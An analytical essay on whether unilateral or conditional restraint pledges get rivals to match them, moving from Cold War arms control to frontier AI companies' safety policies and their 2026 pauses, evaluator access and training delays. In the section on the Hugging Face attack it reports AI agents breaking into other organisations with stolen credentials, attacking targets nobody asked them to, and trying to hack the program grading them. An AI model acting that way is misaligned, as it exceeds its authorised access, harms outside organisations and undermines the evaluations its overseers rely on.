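William Rose examined pledges more directly in *U.S. Unilateral Arms Control Initiatives* (1988). He compared six cases in which the United States held back from testing, producing or deploying a weapon in the hope that the Soviet Union would do the same, and used them to test hypotheses about which conditions favour success. The cases include both successes and failures, which makes the comparison more useful than a collection of famous successes.

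The title of Rose's later article, *Single-Shot, Conditional Unilateral Arms Control Initiatives* (1992), describes six initiatives as single and conditional, whereas GRIT calls for a long series of steps that continue even if the other side does not respond. If these are the same six, the Soviet Union showed restraint in response to at least some one-time, conditional offers. Six cases are still too few to separate several causes. For example, if the successful initiatives came when relations were good and the weapon was unimportant, we cannot tell which of the two mattered.

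### What separated success from failure

States had less room to cheat when their rivals could observe whether they were keeping a commitment. Atmospheric nuclear tests, tank divisions and satellite debris are fairly easy to detect, while the doubts about compliance concerned biological laboratories and stored warheads, which are easier to hide. But observing a state's restraint did not make an unwilling rival reciprocate. The United States kept testing nuclear weapons even though it knew Gorbachev had stopped.

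A rival's willingness to reciprocate depended more on conditions inside that state. In 1991 the Soviet Union was short of money and had finished modernising its strategic forces, so it had its own reasons to accept Bush's invitation. In 1985 the United States still wanted to test new weapons, and it declined to join the Soviet moratorium on nuclear testing. Bidgood and Revill suggest that unilateral steps may work better once weapons development has levelled off. AI capabilities are still advancing quickly, so 1985 is the closer precedent for a developer considering pausing first.

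Governments found it easier to move first when they were giving up something of low military value, as Nixon and Bush were, but their rivals did not always reciprocate. The United States gave up little with its anti-satellite pledge, and Russia and China still rejected it. The 1988 troop cuts are the clearest exception to the pattern of giving up little, because they reduced the Soviet Union's ability to attack.

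A treaty can preserve restraint after the leaders who agreed to it are gone. The test ban of 1963 still binds its members, while argument over whether Russia carried out the informal cuts of 1991 has lasted decades. But a treaty without inspection did not stop the Soviet biological weapons programme, and some informal restraint has also lasted. The American halt in nuclear testing has continued since 1992, although the comprehensive test-ban treaty of 1996 is not in force. Anews' *UN chief says nuclear tests shatter trust, wants global test ban* (2026) reports that nine states that must ratify the treaty before it can take effect, including the United States, Russia and China, have yet to do so.

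All these comparisons rest on a few cases that people remember, and successes are easier to remember than failures. Suppose governments made 100 unilateral offers and 20 succeeded. If historians wrote about 18 of the successes but only 8 of the failures, readers would see a success rate of 69 per cent (18 of 26) instead of the true 20 per cent.

Less famous cases had mixed results. India and Pakistan each declared a halt to nuclear testing after their 1998 tests, and both have kept to it through repeated crises without a treaty. Russia said in 2019 that it would not deploy certain ground-launched missiles in a region unless the United States did so first. The United States showed no interest in discussing the offer until early 2022, and Russia ended its moratorium in August 2025.

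Governments also choose when to make an offer. Bush made his when relations were good, his own forces wanted some of the cuts, and both countries had largely finished modernising. Gorbachev's quick reply is therefore weak evidence of how a hostile rival in the middle of a build-up would have answered.

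## How did company safety policies come to depend on rivals?

Frontier developers' first safety policies based limits mainly on what the developers' models could do, and mentioned rivals only in exceptions. In February 2026, Anthropic changed its policy for its most capable future models. It now promises to delay them only if no rival is close behind, or if every close rival has strong safeguards.

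### If-then commitments and the Seoul promise

The early policies consist largely of if-then commitments, which depend on a model's capability. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023, and his *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explained how such commitments could work in practice. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025.

His main example is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of building and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may offer such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice. It must also protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, well enough that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not release or even store the model.

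Karnofsky hoped this would appeal to people who disagreed about the danger. Those who expected such a model soon would get safeguards soon, while those who never expected one would have to do little more than test. But the practical tests are much easier than building a weapon. A model that fails them is probably safe, but passing them doesn't show that a model is dangerous, which later caused Anthropic a great deal of trouble.

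Some proposals already let a developer set aside its safety commitments because of a rival's progress. Karnofsky suggested that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause, for use if someone not following similar rules came close to building more capable models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had proposed a more demanding clause in 2023, which Karnofsky quotes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his 2026 account of Anthropic's change. Under that clause, a developer could keep going only after exhausting other ways to prevent the risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

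In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Each promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. If a company could not keep a model's risk below its thresholds, it promised not to develop or deploy the model. These promises did not depend on what rivals did, but each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model's risk exceeded them.

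Four more companies joined later. In 2025, METR counted twelve of the twenty that had published a framework. Zhipu AI and the French company Mistral AI were among those that had not. Publishing a framework was also much easier than abandoning a model.

### Rivals in the OpenAI, Google and Meta policies

Long before this, in its 2018 Charter, OpenAI had promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did, and to start assisting that project. OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. As in a condition precedent, a rival's conduct would trigger OpenAI's restraint, but the rival would have to be ahead and careful, and would not have to stop its own work. A leading company that could rely on this promise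 would have less reason to hurry. However, OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values, so no competitor can know in advance that it qualifies.

The main rules in OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, depended on capability alone. As Karnofsky describes it, OpenAI graded each model's risk in four categories after applying safeguards. It could release only models graded "medium" or below, and could continue developing only those graded "high" or below.

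OpenAI revised its safety policy in 2025 so that it may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

This exception is easier to justify for misuse than for accidents. If a terrorist can already get the same help from a competitor's model, withholding OpenAI's model protects few people. But a model that might escape its developer's control adds risk even if a competitor's model is just as dangerous. If two such models each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does so is almost 10 per cent.

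The 2024 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework said that if a model reached a dangerous capability before the safeguards were ready, the company would put development or deployment on hold or add other precautions. In 2025 the company described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. General inaction across the industry would be enough to meet this condition, whereas OpenAI can use its exception only after a particular release by a particular competitor.

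Meta's 2025 framework depended on rivals less visibly. The test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. If a competitor releases an equally capable model, Meta's own model can therefore fall below the most serious threshold without Meta invoking an exception.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023, following a framework that the researcher Paul Christiano and METR, then called ARC Evals, were developing. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more capable models, and Anthropic promised to pause training or release whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The second version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), described this as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without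 adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept this wording, but Anthropic gave up the promise nine months later.

Both early versions had exceptions tied to rivals' actions. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an emergency. According to *Responsible Scaling Comparing Government Guidance and Company Policy*, a review by the think tank IAPS, that exception covered only the company's response to a bad actor scaling dangerously fast.

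The 2024 exception was broader. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another frontier developer had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, and this put the world at serious risk. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate. OpenAI's 2025 exception uses much the same reasoning.

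Anthropic had also begun to adjust requirements that proved awkward. In October 2024 it reported several small breaches of its own policy, including tests finished three days late, and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. These changes were minor, and Anthropic disclosed them and gave technical reasons, but they showed that the company could revise a requirement at about the time it had to meet it.

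### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective 24 February, separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. The industry-wide recommendations were much more demanding, and Anthropic said it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promised to follow the spirit of the recommendations in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which at the time meant models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

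- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends once it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".
- **Its competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong arguments for safety, it will match or exceed their protections and delay until it does.

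Anthropic added a weaker promise. If a competitor had a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, the company would make a significant effort to match it, but would not necessarily delay to do so.

If a careless rival is close behind, neither duty to delay applies. A race is most dangerous in this situation, but stopping alone is also most likely to let the careless rival take the lead. Anthropic's remaining obligations are mostly to explain itself. If the risk from the industry's models is high and Anthropic wants to continue partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, must approve the report when this argument plays a major role.

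The table shows how the companies' conditions about rivals changed.

| Policy | What rivals do | Effect on the company's restraint |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | A careful rival nears artificial general intelligence first | Begins |
| Anthropic, 2023 | A bad actor scales dangerously fast | May weaken in an emergency |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival reaches a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards | May weaken |
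| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May weaken, within stated limits |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar safeguards | May weaken |
| Anthropic, 2026 | No rival is close, or all close rivals have strong safeguards | A duty to delay begins |

The change in the last row also reverses the effect of uncertainty. Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic's own requirements stayed in force if it could not tell what a rival was doing, whereas version 3.0 leaves it free to continue. This matters because Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies.

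Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, most recently in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July. Anthropic kept the conditions about rivals but added that it could pause in other cases too, and "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. A model now counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automated research has plausibly doubled the overall pace of AI progress. The pace test is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall pace constant.

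### Why Anthropic changed course

Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argued that if one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

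In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) judged the old policy partly successful. The policy had pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had since begun to require such documents. Rivals did follow a first mover here, but they followed it in writing policies and adding filters, which were affordable. Anthropic met its ASL-3 standard at what it considered a reasonable cost, so rivals never had to choose whether to match a long pause.

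The higher levels would have been far harder to meet. Anthropic cited a study by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security able to withstand the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A company that had promised such security before building a certain model would have to stop, perhaps for years, until it had that security. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and cared more about competitiveness.

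Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, doubted that a pause would persuade rivals to stop too. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he says the prisoner's dilemma does not describe the present race, because some companies not far behind would see a pause by the leaders as an opportunity. Players in the prisoner's dilemma also gain by exploiting a rival's restraint, so his point may be that these companies do not want even a mutual halt. If he is right, neither a friendly gesture nor a conditional promise would stop them. He does not name the companies, so the claim is hard to check.

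### The pressure on honest assessment

Karnofsky also argues that hard thresholds made it harder to judge risk honestly. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the models are safe, but passing does not show that they are dangerous either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

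In this grey zone, much depended on the company's own judgement. Deciding that a model had crossed one of the highest thresholds would have committed Anthropic to a pause that could badly damage it, and Karnofsky thought the pause would bring little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", or to say that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

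Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it wanted. This doubt led it to publish a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway.

Karnofsky's account is credible because it is unflattering to Anthropic, his employer. It supports Anthropic's decision to remove the automatic pause, but it also supports keeping the pause and letting an independent body decide when a model has crossed a threshold.

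Version 3.0 may also have moved the pressure onto Anthropic's assessment of its competitors. Anthropic can now avoid a delay by concluding that its lead is not significant, or that one competitor's safeguards are weak. Both are matters of judgement, and a company that wants to keep training has a reason to reach either conclusion. Outside reviewers could restrain it, but the policy requires a full external review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits a significant amount of information. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request one.

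### Was the old promise unconditional?

Anthropic could always revise its safety policy, and the policy's exceptions for rivals were public. Read strictly, the policy did not commit the company to pausing regardless of what rivals did. Critics replied that readers had good reason to think it did. The commitment appeared in the policy's opening sentence, while the exception described an unusual emergency. Critics also said that employees had told outsiders for years that the policy bound the company, and had rebuked people who doubted it.

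In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky largely concedes the point about impressions, writing that it was easy to believe Anthropic had committed to pausing alone and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". He adds that the plan, as he saw it, was never to get careful companies to slow down while others did not. His account is consistent with METR's 2023 escape clause, but it makes the lack of a prominent condition in Anthropic's own policy harder to excuse. METR published that clause about a week after Anthropic's first policy took effect, and more than a year before the 2024 revision.

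The critics' best argument is that Anthropic should have stated the condition from the start. A policy that said "we will hold back at this level if these competitors do" would have given competitors a reason to respond. The unconditional wording gave Anthropic a reputation as a company that would stop alone, and people may have joined or supported it for that reason. Anthropic had already benefited from that reputation when it withdrew the promise, without ever having stopped alone.

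Many critics nevertheless agreed that the old policy was unworkable, and preferred an open change to a quiet one just before a release. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund also preferred honesty to promises a company would not keep. But they worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Karnofsky argued that waiting until the last moment would have sent a worse signal, because rivals would have seen a company abandon its rules as soon as they became inconvenient.

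### What later promises are worth

The reversal should lower trust in Anthropic less if a company that normally keeps burdensome promises would probably have done the same. Suppose an observer thought there was a 50 per cent chance that Anthropic was such a company. If 20 per cent of such companies and 80 per cent of others would make a change like this, that estimate should fall to 20 per cent. But if the old policy was so unworkable that 60 per cent of promise-keepers would also have changed it, and the figure for other companies was still 80 per cent, the estimate should fall only to 43 per cent.

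The highest security standard was impossible to meet, and Anthropic announced the change before it had to pause. Both facts support the smaller fall. Competition was foreseeable in 2023, which supports the larger fall, because a company that took its promises seriously would have been less likely to make one that competition could so easily undo.

Other developers' promises also lose some value. Karnofsky does not believe that any frontier company will slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. If a leading author of such policies expects this, rivals should heavily discount a promise to pause that a company can rewrite itself. In Fearon's terms, a public promise ties a leader's hands only if the leader would be punished for breaking it. Investors, at least, did not punish Anthropic much, since it later raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Employees and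 regulators may remember longer, but they have fewer ways to punish a company.

Punishing every revision would have a drawback too, because companies that expect blame for any retreat may promise only what they already do. Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first policy had he known people would treat it as unchangeable. For a rival deciding whether to slow down, though, a modest promise it can rely on is more useful than an unreliable, ambitious one.

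The reversal may be more useful to governments than to rivals. Karnofsky expects regulators to conclude from it either that companies' statements about safety can't be relied on or that companies cannot keep the risk low without regulation. He thinks both conclusions are mostly true.

Anthropic is more candid in its new conditions than in its old promise, but competitors will find them hard to use. The conditions don't name any competitor or specify how to measure a significant lead, and Anthropic decides whether they apply. The second duty would apply only if every close competitor demonstrated strong safeguards, so no competitor could trigger it alone. Even if they all did, outsiders could not easily tell whether Anthropic had broken its word or found the evidence too weak.

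Anthropic's unconditional commitments are easier to check. It promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and to grade itself publicly against a list of safety goals. In April 2026 it announced that it had met two of those goals by starting ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Competitors can see whether Anthropic keeps these promises, but meeting the goals is a far smaller sacrifice than a long delay in training, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic would accept such a delay.

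## Which pledges of 2026 did rivals match?

In 2026 a rival quickly matched one pledge. On 12 September Anthropic promised to let outside assessors work inside the company, and OpenAI promised the same within hours. No developer took up Anthropic's June offer to slow down if others did. When Anthropic delayed a training run in November, OpenAI responded with a different proposal.

| Date | Pledge or step | Does it depend on rivals? | Cost to its maker | Response |
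|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic expects to slow or pause if others near the frontier verifiably do | Yes, before restraint begins | High, but only if rivals act | Nobody took it up |
| July | Employees ask for the means to slow down together | They promise no restraint | Small | Anthropic's chief executive adopts their slogan |
| August and September | OpenAI pauses training and withholds a model | No | "Real competitive cost", by its own account | OpenAI cannot tell whether rivals keep similar standards |
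| 12 September | Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators | No | Staff time and the risk of leaks | OpenAI promises the same that day |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | They sign together | Small | None needed |
| 30 November | Anthropic delays its next large training run by at least six weeks | No | Disputed | OpenAI announces no similar delay |
| 30 November | Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to build the next | No | Moderate if it lasts | OpenAI announces no similar wait |

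### Two appeals that bound nobody

In March, protesters asked the leading developers to promise to pause if the others did. In June, Anthropic wrote in an essay titled *When AI builds itself* that it would expect to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so.

This is a condition precedent, because rivals must act before Anthropic does. "Would expect to" is closer to a forecast than a promise, and the wording does not specify how many rivals must slow down, by how much, or who would verify it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". That assumes every rival would have to join. Anthropic's wording covers only those near the frontier, though no single rival can commit the whole group.

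A later statement makes the June offer harder to rely on. In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Slowing down is compatible with both statements, but a rival that reads both has reason to doubt that Anthropic would welcome the full pause it said it would expect to join.

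*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' July petition, asked for tools that would let developers slow down together, but did not ask any company to slow down first. Rivals therefore had no pledge to match, although Amodei adopted the title phrase in September.

### The Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's pauses

In July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, detected an intrusion into its systems. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI was responsible. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their performance.

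Other developers soon reported similar incidents. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its staff had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. On 5 August Meta reported a break-in by its Muse model, and on 18 September Google reported three by Gemini. Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

OpenAI slowed down first. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models it meant to release. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* adds that OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold. In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and on 28 September it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

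OpenAI took these steps regardless of what rivals did, and they slowed its work. But any developer whose agents had just broken into another company, even an exploitative one, would have strong reasons of its own to stop and repair its controls. OpenAI said it paused in August because it needed to meet higher internal standards. Rivals could learn from these steps that OpenAI took the incident seriously, but not whether it would hold back when nothing had gone wrong.

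OpenAI's pauses also show a weakness in Anthropic's June statement. OpenAI, a rival near the frontier, had slowed down more than once, but outsiders could not tell whether this met the statement's condition.

### A promise matched within hours

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps: embedded evaluators at each frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. The evaluators would be outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. They would check that a developer follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors who work alongside a bank's own staff.

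"Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now," he wrote. He called on governments to require other frontier companies to match it, but did not make Anthropic's commitment depend on whether they did.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier and that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks. He may therefore have used the essay as an occasion to announce something he already wanted to do.

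Other leaders gave general support. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the proposal. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

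Altman gave more detail two days later. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports that OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that the work is safe enough, before reinforcement learning runs that it expects to make a model much more capable. Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping, and that companies need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before acting. He hoped other laboratories would build on OpenAI's practice.

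Anthropic carried out its promise within about five weeks. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Two other evaluators, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and Accenture's AI business Faculty, were at an earlier stage.

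The terms could have been different. Reuters had reported that same week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, because they feared for their trade secrets. Admitting evaluators is a smaller sacrifice than halting training, but it still carries a risk to trade secrets.

OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge within hours but was slower than Anthropic to act on it. In mid-October, OpenAI had still only promised to admit evaluators, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

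On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI jointly signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to independent evaluations. The accord extended a version of Anthropic's September promise to developers that had not responded with their own, and because all six signed together, none had to commit before the others. But companies have reasons to accept a president's invitation that are unrelated to trust in one another. Donald Trump had also rejected a slowdown, as Alberto notes, so the accord is weak evidence that the signatories would agree to one.

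### Six weeks and fourteen days

The November essay addressed the pace of development as well as access. Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns its basic abilities from a large body of data. Amodei said no particular incident prompted the decision. He would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with the company's progress on safety by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

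UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes how Anthropic is using the time. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others are following. The company now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make theft harder, and has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller-scale research continues, which Amodei acknowledged will recover some, but by no means all, of the lost time.

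The second step is a waiting period. For 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on more capable ones. Safety work is exempt. Amodei calls this an experiment. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days from every frontier developer and to let a qualified agency extend it.

Neither step depends on what rivals do. Amodei also has little faith in voluntary imitation, and argues in the essay that only a law can ensure that all developers comply.

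### How much delay the steps produce

Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, expected a much smaller effect. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but thought this estimate slightly too low.

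A six-week delay can have such a small effect because Anthropic has not stopped its research. Its staff and models can keep looking for better methods, and the January run can use whatever they find. A waiting period recurs with every new model and interrupts the process Amodei fears most, in which AI speeds up the development of more AI.

Lifland's estimates for the waiting periods are therefore much larger.

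| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The figures are medians of wide ranges. Those in the first row assume that Anthropic keeps its rule the whole time AI is taking over AI research, but so far it has promised only an experiment. Those in the second row assume that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland considers generous. The milestones would be delayed by these amounts only if the developer that reaches them first observes the wait.

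Amodei and Lifland may both be right, since they measure different things. Anthropic could lose customers and part of its lead if a base model arrives six weeks late, even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise. Rivals, however, want to know how much progress Anthropic has given up in the race itself. If it has given up two or three days, an exploitative developer could accept the same delay with little loss.

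Weeks before the essay, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if the delay set Anthropic back a full six weeks, the company would lose about 12 per cent of a year's work and still advance much faster than it had the year before.

### What rivals did next

OpenAI responded a few hours after the November essay with *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities and letting developers raise the limits as safety methods improve. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before crossing each capability threshold. OpenAI offered no delay to match Anthropic's.

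Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) notes that they called on other leading developers to make the same commitment. Such a promise doesn't restrict a developer until it is about to build superintelligence and believes that it would lose control, and the developer itself would judge whether that was the case.

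In a smaller but more concrete offer, OpenAI published its progress over time in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, although competitors could learn something from the figures. Amodei welcomed this as a step toward a common measure of capability. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI calculates the figures with its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. It also notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should lie, who would verify compliance or what would follow a breach.

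OpenAI also gave a reason why unilateral steps are hard to sustain, saying that it was making safety decisions, such as its September pause, without knowing whether other laboratories kept comparable standards. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had each slowed some of their work, but on different dates and in different ways, so neither could easily tell whether the other was matching it. The exchange resembles Keohane's diffuse reciprocity more than a trade of one pause for another.

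It is not yet clear how Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI will respond to the delay and the waiting period. A few days is too short to reschedule a large training run, so a company that intends to follow might not have said so yet.

They kept releasing products in the meantime. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a report scornful of Amodei's plan. Google said the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents. OpenAI seems to have resumed releases too, since HK01's *ChatGPT面世4周年 OpenAI拋出震撼底線* links to a headline announcing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol.

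These releases suggest that the September agreement on pacing had not noticeably slowed the flow of new models. They do not show that anyone exploited Anthropic's restraint, because a company selling a model in November may have trained it months earlier, before learning of any delay.

### The sceptics' case

Some sceptics think Anthropic timed its restraint for investors. Its shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion. The second essay appeared 11 days later, and the shares rose 15.9 per cent that day. Tech Trenches concludes that investors did not treat six weeks as a cost, but admits that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the essay.

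Anthropic had already disclosed in the prospectus it filed on 26 October that it had recently postponed a pretraining run by more than a month, and it warned investors there that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors. The essay is therefore weaker as an announcement, but the delay is more credible, because a company risks legal liability if it makes a false statement in a prospectus. For this reason, even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic postponed something.

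The explanation fits OpenAI less well. The Brazilian report *Altman e Musk endossam fala de CEO da Anthropic sobre riscos* (2026) notes that on the day Altman promised to admit evaluators, he also ruled out a public offering in 2026. He said the company had too much else to do, including work on safety. OpenAI still has customers and private investors to please.

Others suspect that the leading companies want regulation to protect their position. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argued that regulating frontier laboratories would let the incumbents, who can afford large legal teams, write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also complained that Amodei had not said how to control the officials who would enforce the rules.

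Parts of Amodei's proposal count against this reading. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises much else in the plan but strongly agrees with him on both points. A company that wanted only protection would more likely ask for a single lenient federal rule and a shield against lawsuits. Le Pogam's point about cost still holds, though, because a start-up would face the full burden just as it reached the frontier.

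A third complaint is that Anthropic kept selling new models while postponing a run that nobody outside the company could see. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Tech Trenches contrasts this with the period from February to June, when Anthropic held back its Mythos model and, by Amodei's account, probably gave up much of a several-month lead.

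But the November steps restrain training and research, which matter more for the race than sales do. The complaint is stronger on verification. Outsiders never saw the original November date, and Anthropic decides for itself when its safety work is good enough and what counts as safety research rather than capabilities research. METR's staff inside the company might be able to confirm some of this.

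### Did the missing condition make the difference?

OpenAI matched the unconditional pledge of September 2026, while nobody took up the conditional statement of June. This does not establish that unconditional pledges work and conditional ones do not, because the two also differed in timing and in how much a rival had to do. The September pledge came two months after an alarming attack, when the rival's leaders were already discussing the problem, and matching it meant admitting a few assessors. The June statement came before the attack, and taking it up would have meant slowing down.

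The comparison is only weak evidence that conditions do harm, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose conditions make no difference, and rivals match an easy pledge after an alarm 70 per cent of the time and a demanding one before it 5 per cent of the time. The observed pattern, in which rivals matched the first but not the second, would then occur in 67 per cent of cases (0.7 × 0.95). Suppose instead that conditions do harm, and rivals match the easy unconditional pledge 90 per cent of the time and the demanding conditional one 2 per cent. The pattern would then occur in 88 per cent of cases. An observer who thought the two theories equally likely should raise the probability that conditions do harm only from 50 to 57 per cent.

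The November steps are more useful evidence because they separate the effect of the sacrifice a pledge involves from the effect of its conditions. Like the September pledge, they were unilateral, and like the June offer, they concerned the pace of development. OpenAI did not match them when it replied. This suggests that the sacrifice mattered more than whether a pledge was conditional, though OpenAI had only hours to respond and had already paused its own training in September.

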